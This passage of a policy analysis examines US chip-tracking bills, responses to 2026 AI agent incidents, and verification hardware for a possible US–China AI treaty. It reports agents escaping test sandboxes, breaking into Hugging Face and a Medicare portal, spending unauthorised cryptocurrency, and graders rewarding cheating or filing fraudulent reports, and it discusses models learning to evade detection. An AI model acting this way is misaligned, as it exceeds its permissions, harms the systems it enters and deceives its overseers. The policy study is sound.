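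Congress could pass "a couple" of measures and still leave out tracking. The Chip Security Act should be the easiest of the three to keep, because it is the mildest and no one voted against it in committee. But because it is mild, it could also pass in a form that requires only certificates. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

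## Would a major AI incident produce chip mandates?

A major AI incident would probably lead to new requirements for AI companies before it led to any for chips. Incidents in 2026 have prompted government inquiries, a bill in Congress and plans for an Australian regulator, and nearly all of these responses concern how companies test, contain and report on their models. An incident could still help the chip bills if investigators traced it to diverted chips, or if it did so much damage that Congress passed most of the security proposals available.

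### What happened in 2026

The incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, according to the German broadcaster DW. Congressman Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents that summer. Meta blamed a configuration mistake by an outside testing company.

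The case that most troubled a government happened in June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that nothing indicated it had reached patients' details. Some of the files were not public (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told the Australian government only in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays among officials in Canberra.

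By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest four all happened in June, and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it.

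In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Under new procedures described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

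These measures did not prevent another incident. A research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access and says a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

### How governments responded

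Australia moved fastest, accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review less than seven weeks after the Medicare breach became public. The review recommended that the government "consider" mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although the headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes reporting as settled. The review also called for options for an offence of failing to prevent an AI safety incident. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

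The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) describes an inquiry that began in the summer into possible breaches of consumer protection law. The Commission can examine unfair or deceptive business practices, which might include a company's promises about safety, but that gives it no obvious reason to ask where chips are.

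Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. It had already asked them how they contain and test their models. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, which would mean it does not cover incidents during testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026).

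Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a powerful model and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

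| Who responded | What they did or proposed | Any duty on chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government | Incident reporting, a regulator, possibly a new offence | None reported, though data centres may face closer oversight |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | None |
| European Commission | Questions, with formal investigations reportedly to follow | None |
| Lieu and Moran | AI Kill Switch Act | None, though companies might have to be able to cut a model's computing power |

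Australia came closest to regulating hardware. *Australia steps up response to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that laws planned for 2027 might include stricter oversight of data centres, but connects this with arguments over which data centres to approve and whether the public accepts them. Those arguments would exist even if no AI agent had ever misbehaved, and planning conditions on data centres would not help anyone find diverted chips.

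### Why an incident favours some remedies over others

After an incident, people look for a measure that would have stopped it. They support proposals that seem to meet that test and put off others, however useful those are for other purposes. Chip tracking would not have stopped any of the incidents described above, because the models ran on chips that American companies lawfully owned or rented, so location checks would have found nothing wrong.

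How officials describe an event also affects which remedies seem to fit. In its *Terms of Reference* for the Australian review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet called the breach an "AI-driven cyber incident" and asked about the government's arrangements for handling one. Reporting deadlines and criminal penalties are standard tools of cyber security policy. A review of how OpenAI trains its models might have recommended other remedies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, suspects that automated graders failed to detect cheating by earlier models and rewarded it.

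The match between an event and the remedy proposed for it can be superficial. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Lieu and Moran therefore had a proposal ready, as the theory of policy windows would predict, and they introduced it two days after the disclosure. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Lieu presented it as an answer to a model that had "gone rogue".

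But the bill would probably not have covered the breach. It applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agent had escaped from a test. (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults.) The bill also covers only companies that offer the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and OpenAI had not yet released the model involved. The EU's law may have a similar gap, because it may exempt research. Both focus on products in use, but the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during development.

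Incident reporting fits the 2026 cases better than chip mandates do, since OpenAI found many of them months late. The company admitted that the field lacks "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven choices a government has to make, including who reports, whether near misses count and what happens after a report. A reporting law could require reports to state which data centre and how many chips a model was using. That would be a small chip governance requirement, and regulators could adopt it without any change to the chips.

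One Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, already links loss of control to hardware. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, but it would only ask for ideas on monitoring hardware and cloud computing. It also predates the 2026 incidents.

Advocates can also link an incident to chip bills that only loosely address it. The Alliance for Secure AI backs the kill switch bill, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, and its head, Brendan Steinhauser, also follows the chip bills. After a serious incident, a group like this could present chip checks and shutdown powers as parts of one plan for keeping AI under control.

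### Disasters that did and did not lead to technical mandates

The closest precedent for a location mandate comes from aviation. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Twenty months later, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes, which took effect in November 2018. French investigators had already recommended studying regular position reports after an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. But the disappearance of Flight 370 made people around the world ask where the plane was, and tracking was the obvious response, whereas no AI incident has yet raised similar public concern about the location of chips.

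The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced a much faster mandate. President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November, 69 days later. It led to stronger cockpit doors, a direct response to the hijackings. It also required airports to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002, although the hijackers had not put bombs in their luggage. A White House commission had recommended more baggage screening in 1997, after TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York, though investigators eventually blamed that explosion on a fuel tank. So after a large enough shock, Congress may pass a measure because it concerns the same general subject and someone has already worked it out.

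A later law prompted by the same attacks suggests that a chip-tracking requirement could be delayed even after it becomes law. Democrats took control of Congress in January 2007, and that August a new law required every shipping container bound for the United States to be scanned before it left a foreign port, starting by July 2012. The Department of Homeland Security has repeatedly extended that deadline because the scanning would be expensive and would need foreign ports' cooperation. Chip audits abroad also need the host country's help, and the drafts of the Chip Security Act give the Secretary of Commerce a waiver.

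The Bhopal disaster led mainly to reporting and planning requirements. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in the Indian city. The same company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, had a leak in August 1985. In October 1986, Congress required companies to tell communities which dangerous chemicals they held and released. In November 1990, it also required them to assess and prevent accidents. It did not order companies to replace the most dangerous chemicals with safer ones, the closest equivalent to redesigning a chip. Australia's response to the Medicare breach has also started with information.

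These cases can't show how often disasters lead to mandates. They do suggest that legislators adopt a location requirement only after an event in which an object went missing, or one so large that they stop checking whether the requirement addresses the problem.

### Four possible incidents

The next incident could differ from those of 2026. The table compares how well each type of remedy would seem to fit four possible incidents. An open-weight model is a trained model that its developer has published for anyone to download and run.

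| Incident | Chip location | Checks on users | Ability to shut down | Laboratory rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using a model trained on diverted chips | Best fit | Useful if the developer also rented chips | Weak, since the developer is abroad | Weak, for the same reason |
| Misuse of a US company's model | No fit | Best fit | Useful for cutting off accounts | Useful before release |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | No fit | Weak | Good fit | Best fit |
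| Loss of control of an open-weight model | Useful for finding large clusters | Good fit at cloud companies | Strongest demand, but hardest to meet | Useful only before release |

**An attack using a model trained on diverted chips** would help the Chip Security Act most. Supporters could argue that regular checks would have exposed the diversion before anyone trained the model. But a finished model does not reliably reveal which chips trained it, so investigators would need purchase records, an informant, or intelligence they might not want to publish, as with the claim that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells. If finding proof took a year, much of the attention to the attack would have faded.

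The developer might also have used rented chips, which would support the case for checks on users, or Huawei chips, which no American rule would track. Congress might blame smuggling anyway. Many members already see chip controls as the main way to slow Chinese AI, so the attacker's nationality could matter more to them than where the chips came from.

**If someone misused an American company's model**, people would ask who the user was and why the company had not stopped them. The chips would be in a lawful data centre, probably in the United States, where the Chip Security Act doesn't apply. Policymakers could take up a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. That rule would bind companies that run chips, so it would count as chip governance in the broad sense, but it would not involve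 tracking the chips.

**Loss of control inside a laboratory** accounts for most of the incidents in the public record of 2026, though on a small scale. The most direct remedies are isolation from the internet, better monitoring and outside inspection. Shutdown powers are also relevant, and they could eventually involve hardware, because a government that ordered a company to stop a model would want proof that no copy was still running. Under the kill switch bill, Homeland Security would check compliance through audits, technical data or site visits. To do this well, inspectors would need to know which machines the company had.

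This kind of incident could even hurt the Chip Security Act, whose supporters insist that tracking does not involve a kill switch. After a loss of control, the most attractive chip measure might be one that could turn chips off, such as Bill Foster's planned licensing bill. That would make foreign buyers more suspicious of tracking.

**An open-weight model** that got out of control would be the hardest to stop. Its developer could not withdraw the copies, and the kill switch bill would not apply to a person running one at home, because it covers commercial services with large revenues. Governments would have to turn to whoever controlled the computers. A chip register could show where the large clusters were, but not which one was running the model.

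Small installations would also be easy to miss. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. One ordinary server with eight H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run it. Even a good tracking system could overlook eight chips. Smaller models can run on home computers, which the chip bill does not cover.

### Would anyone heed a warning shot?

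People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an incident that reveals a serious danger while there is still time to act. They disagree about whether anyone would act. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was optimistic in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He expected AI to develop gradually enough for problems to appear in weaker systems first, and he expected researchers to fix the causes rather than hide the symptoms.

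Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, disagreed in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He argued that if COVID-19, which killed millions, did not persuade governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, they would not manage the harder task of coordinating on AI. But people still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so it was never clear that such a ban would address the pandemic's cause. Governments' failure to act may therefore reflect disagreement about the cause more than a tendency to ignore warnings.

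Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, doubted that AI companies would stop even after catching a model trying to escape. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), he imagined colleagues dismissing the behaviour as a fluke and warning that a pause would only help competitors. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which is partial evidence against his view, but it resumed after two weeks in one case and 11 days in the other.

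A warning can also lead people to fix the wrong thing. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a scenario in which developers penalise the misbehaviour they can see, incidents become rarer and everyone relaxes, although the models may only have learned to avoid detection. According to Bengio, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports on an evaluation on 6 October, five days after the company's second pause ended. If the graders are unreliable, a fall in reported incidents is weak evidence of safety.

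Repetition may dull the response too. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and engaged in some deception. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that "we have become numb to all this". He was describing people who follow the subject closely. Most voters have not read these incident reports, so a visible accident could still surprise them.

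Surveys are only of limited use in predicting that reaction. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. This suggests that the public would be receptive to regulation after an incident. But the question did not mention chips, and people who want more regulation could be satisfied with testing rules, a new regulator or a shutdown law.

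The available measures will also change soon. Lieu becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January 2027, when his party takes control of the House, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. If an incident happened next year, House leaders would therefore have rules for AI laboratories ready. If the Chip Security Act has become law by then, its supporters would not need another vote. Under Huizenga's June redraft, Commerce would spend 2027 deciding which checks to require, and an attack that year traced to smuggled chips could persuade it to choose pings over certificates.

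## Would US–China AI talks create demand for chips that can verify a treaty?

The talks would create demand for such chips if they produced limits on what AI developers may do, but so far they have not come close. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep discussing AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Checking these commitments does not require special chips. If a treaty limited the training of large models, however, each government would want evidence about computers in the other's territory. That would create demand for verification-ready hardware, meaning chips or servers built so that outside parties could check compliance with an AI agreement. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would supply only a small part of that evidence.

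### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November that year, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way of checking this.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced less in writing on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but doesn't mention AI. But Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed there to a new round of talks on AI safety. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

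The clearest agreement came from Xi's visit to Washington that September. Each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that the governments had not said in public statements who would staff the channel.

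Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American expectation, and it included no commitment to slow development.

US and Chinese accounts of the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen differ. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout, in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), does not mention this agreement. In that readout, Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent also described the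 commitment in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then major operations. The second version would let a computer make smaller decisions alone, such as when to fire at an incoming drone.

| Meeting | Agreed, by both governments' accounts | Proposed, or reported by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI in the White House's list | A new round of AI safety talks, according to the press |
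| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No AI measure in the Chinese readout | Human involvement in military decisions (Bessent); coordination on AI security (Xi) |

Chips can't verify the military promise, whichever version is right, because they can't detect whether an officer approved a strike. No army would let foreigners watch its commanders to find out. The incident channel depends on officials' willingness to report bad news. Governments also sign promises that nobody can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification and which governments have notoriously violated. So even successful talks could end in a joint declaration that creates no demand for hardware.

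### What a limit on training would require

Suppose the two governments agreed that nobody would train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without joint approval. The number of operations is a rough guide to how capable a model will be. The governments would then have to know about every group of chips large enough to break the limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that known data centres follow the rules, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that nobody has hidden a large stock of existing chips. The paper also compares the measures in eight detailed proposals for AI agreements.

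| Measure | Proposals that include it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Satellite surveillance | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Verification features on the chip | 4 |
| Monitoring devices outside the chip | 4 |
| Kill switches | 4 |

A register of chip locations is among the most common features of the proposals, and the closest to the American chip bills. Features that report what a chip is computing are less common, partly because inspectors and cameras could provide some of the same information. Half the proposals include kill switches, which supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried hard to distance the bill from.

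Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are technically manageable. As a last resort, inspectors can have a known data centre switched off. New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But the paper covers only what is technically possible, not whether China or the United States would admit inspectors to its chip factories.

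Hidden chips are the main weakness in verifying a treaty. Epoch AI has located the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

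Whether that is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. If training runs at perhaps 40% of an H100's top speed, which is typical, 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which leaves plenty of time to find the site through informants or electricity records. If the limit were 10²⁵, the same site could break it in a month. DeepSeek's reported cluster for V3, with 2,048 chips, would draw only about 2 megawatts at the same power per chip, so a satellite search could easily miss it.

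### Shavit's 2023 design, step by step

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how an inspector could check training at known data centres without seeing a company's secrets. In full, the fingerprinting scheme runs as follows:

1. Countries that produce chips record each new one and its owner, so that nobody can build up an uncounted stock.
2. Low-level software on each chip occasionally saves a copy of part of the model in its memory. Training constantly changes the numbers that make up a model, so the copy works as a fingerprint of that run at that moment.
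3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm that nobody has altered the logging software, and collect the fingerprints.
5. The developer produces the transcript that matches each fingerprint. Both sides work with hashes, short codes calculated from the data, so the inspectors don't need to read the data itself.
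6. Inspector and developer jointly check, in a secure setting, that retraining from the transcript would lead to the fingerprint.
7. The inspectors compare the transcript with the treaty. They can see how much computing the run used, for instance, or whether the training data included code for cyberattacks.

Inspectors can keep the number of checks low by choosing chips at random. If 1% of a country's declared chips took part in a forbidden run, and each kept at least one fingerprint of it, about 300 random checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one of those chips. The number of checks needed is almost the same whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million.

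Shavit acknowledged the scheme's limits. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use in 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them. The scheme would not stop anyone from copying a finished model or running it on home computers. It also assumes that the most dangerous models will continue to need very large training runs.

### What has changed since 2023

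A treaty signed today would start with far more existing chips to find than one signed in 2023. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million. However, more chips now have useful security features, such as the H100's signed statements about its software.

Leading developers now put much more of their computing into reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did for V3. In that stage, the chips spend much of their time running the model to produce attempts at problems, so an inspector would find it harder to tell training from ordinary use. A transcript would also have to include a huge number of those attempts, or a reliable way to reproduce them.

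Newer proposals depend less on the chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. An attached device could measure a server's power use or the data entering and leaving it to help show whether the server is training a large model. Inspectors could seal the device in place and return to check the seal. Much of this equipment has yet to be built or seriously tested, but it could in principle be added to servers already running, including those with Chinese chips.

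The field has plenty of ideas for verifying AI agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists up to a hundred policies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Testing these ideas against people who are trying to cheat would now be more useful than adding to the list.

### Why export controls and treaties need different features

Both governments would have to believe the results of a treaty check, while only the US Commerce Department has to believe those of an export-control check. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept evidence about American data centres that depended on Nvidia's secret keys, because Washington might be able to make the company issue false statements. American officials would have the same worry about keys from Huawei.

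One partial answer from arms-control specialists is for the inspected side to supply several identical devices, from which inspectors choose some to use and others to take apart. This makes tampering with every device very risky. The method suits a box attached to a server better than a processor, since few laboratories could examine billions of transistors for a hidden change.

| | Chip Security Act | Treaty limiting training |
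|---|---|---|
| Who must trust the result | The US Commerce Department | Both governments |
| What it must establish | Whether someone has diverted a chip | How much computing went into a model, and for what |
| Which chips it covers | Advanced chips exported under American rules | Every large cluster, including those in the United States and those with Huawei chips |
| Who might cheat | Smugglers and their customers | Governments with expert hackers |
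| A Blackwell chip at a declared site in Beijing | Evidence of a breach | No problem |

The last row could cause trouble in a negotiation. A treaty would ask China to declare all its large clusters, including any built with smuggled chips. If American prosecutors could use those declarations, Chinese owners would have a strong reason to hide the chips, and treaty inspectors would find hidden chips the hardest to detect. Washington might have to offer an amnesty for past smuggling, and asking Congress for one would be unpopular after the Megaspeed affair.

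### Would an American tracking law help or hurt?

A tracking law would give regulators practice. The Commerce Department would learn how often chips fail a check for innocent reasons, how to investigate failures and what the work costs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if officials can follow every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. Starting a register now would make that search smaller, because each year without tracking adds more chips to it.

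The Chip Security Act would only partly meet the need for treaty verification, because its register is optional and it leaves out chips inside the United States. China would be unlikely to accept a treaty that exempted American data centres, so negotiators would need a second system to cover them.

China's internet regulator has already treated American proposals for tracking as evidence of backdoors. If Commerce then used location data mainly to stop Chinese companies from getting chips, officials in Beijing would expect treaty data to serve the same purpose. Former American officials also told Chow that talks on AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for persuading Washington to hold talks, but it gives Beijing another reason to be suspicious of them.

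Export controls might still help bring China into an agreement. Shavit suggested that the United States might be able to relax its restrictions if the two governments could agree on permitted uses of controlled chips and verify them. China would accept inspections and get better chips in return. China was probably more likely to accept such a deal in 2023 than it is now. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, as it tried to build up its own supply. But he also thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind, so access to something better than the H200 might still be valuable to China.

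A law requiring location checks on exported chips would probably make later talks slightly easier technically and slightly harder politically. Export controls have already done most of the damage to trust, and location checks would add only a little more. A law that let Washington switch off chips abroad would do much more damage, because Chinese negotiators could never rule out that treaty equipment had the same function. An American offer to accept location checks in its own data centres would build more trust than any technical improvement to the checks.

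### Does the hardware or the agreement come first?

The history of nuclear test bans suggests that talks create most of the demand for verification technology, and that the technology then limits what the talks can achieve. In the spring of 1958, President Eisenhower persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to have experts study how to detect nuclear tests. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August and concluded that a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. On 31 October, diplomats began negotiating a ban.

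New data from American underground tests that autumn showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The United States responded with a large research programme in seismology, Vela Uniform. From 1961 it installed standard instruments at about 120 stations around the world. Seismology had received little money before the negotiations gave governments a reason to pay for it.

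Instruments for detecting underground nuclear tests were not good enough by the time the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty on 5 August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which continued for decades. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three.

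A 1974 US–Soviet treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it didn't enter into force until December 1990. Before it did, the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites in 1988 and agreed on stricter verification. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996, with a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities and laboratories. Most of that network now exists, but the treaty is still not in force, so good monitoring hardware doesn't guarantee that a treaty will take effect.

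An AI treaty would be harder to verify than a nuclear test ban in one respect. Seismic waves cross borders, so the United States could learn something about Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet permission. Training a model produces no such signal, apart from heat and electricity use at very large sites. Useful evidence would have to come from inside the other country's data centres, so the two countries would need to cooperate much earlier.

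Timing also matters, because chips take years to redesign. If the two governments signed a treaty in late 2027 and asked for new features only then, the first suitable chips would arrive around 2030, and millions of older ones would still be running. Attached devices could shorten the wait. This delay is a reason to fund research and trials before there is a treaty, as Vela Uniform did while diplomats were still negotiating. It is a weaker reason to make chipmakers build in treaty features now, since nobody knows which limit the features would have to check.

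A modern version of the 1958 conference would be a modest next step. American and Chinese engineers could study whether attached devices can measure the size of a training run, and publish what they agree on. The exchanges on testing that Bessent described might lead to that, but testing measures what a model can do rather than how many chips trained it.

### What the 2026 pacing proposals ask for

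In 2026, AI company employees asked for verification more directly than the US or Chinese government did. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. They wanted the tools to be ready before anyone decided to use them.

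In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic made narrower proposals, calling for outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures rely mainly on people with access to the company. Counting chips wouldn't show whether a company was respecting the wait, because the same machines could be serving customers or designing a new model. Records of each computing job could show this, and Shavit's scheme tries to make such records trustworthy.

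On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. An inspector could run that test on any model a company handed over, but would need an account of all the company's large training runs to know whether it had a stronger one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That shift would also make training harder to verify.

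David Sacks, who advises Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Verification could have that effect, since sealed servers and resident inspectors would cost a small company a larger share of its budget than OpenAI. Rules that apply only to very large clusters would spare most small companies, as Shavit intended. But a threshold high enough to answer Sacks's objection also leaves more room for hidden clusters, which makes a treaty with China harder to enforce.

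President Trump has a broader objection. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As long as that remains his policy, American negotiators have no limit to verify, and any early demand for treaty hardware will have to come from researchers and companies willing to try it in their own data centres.
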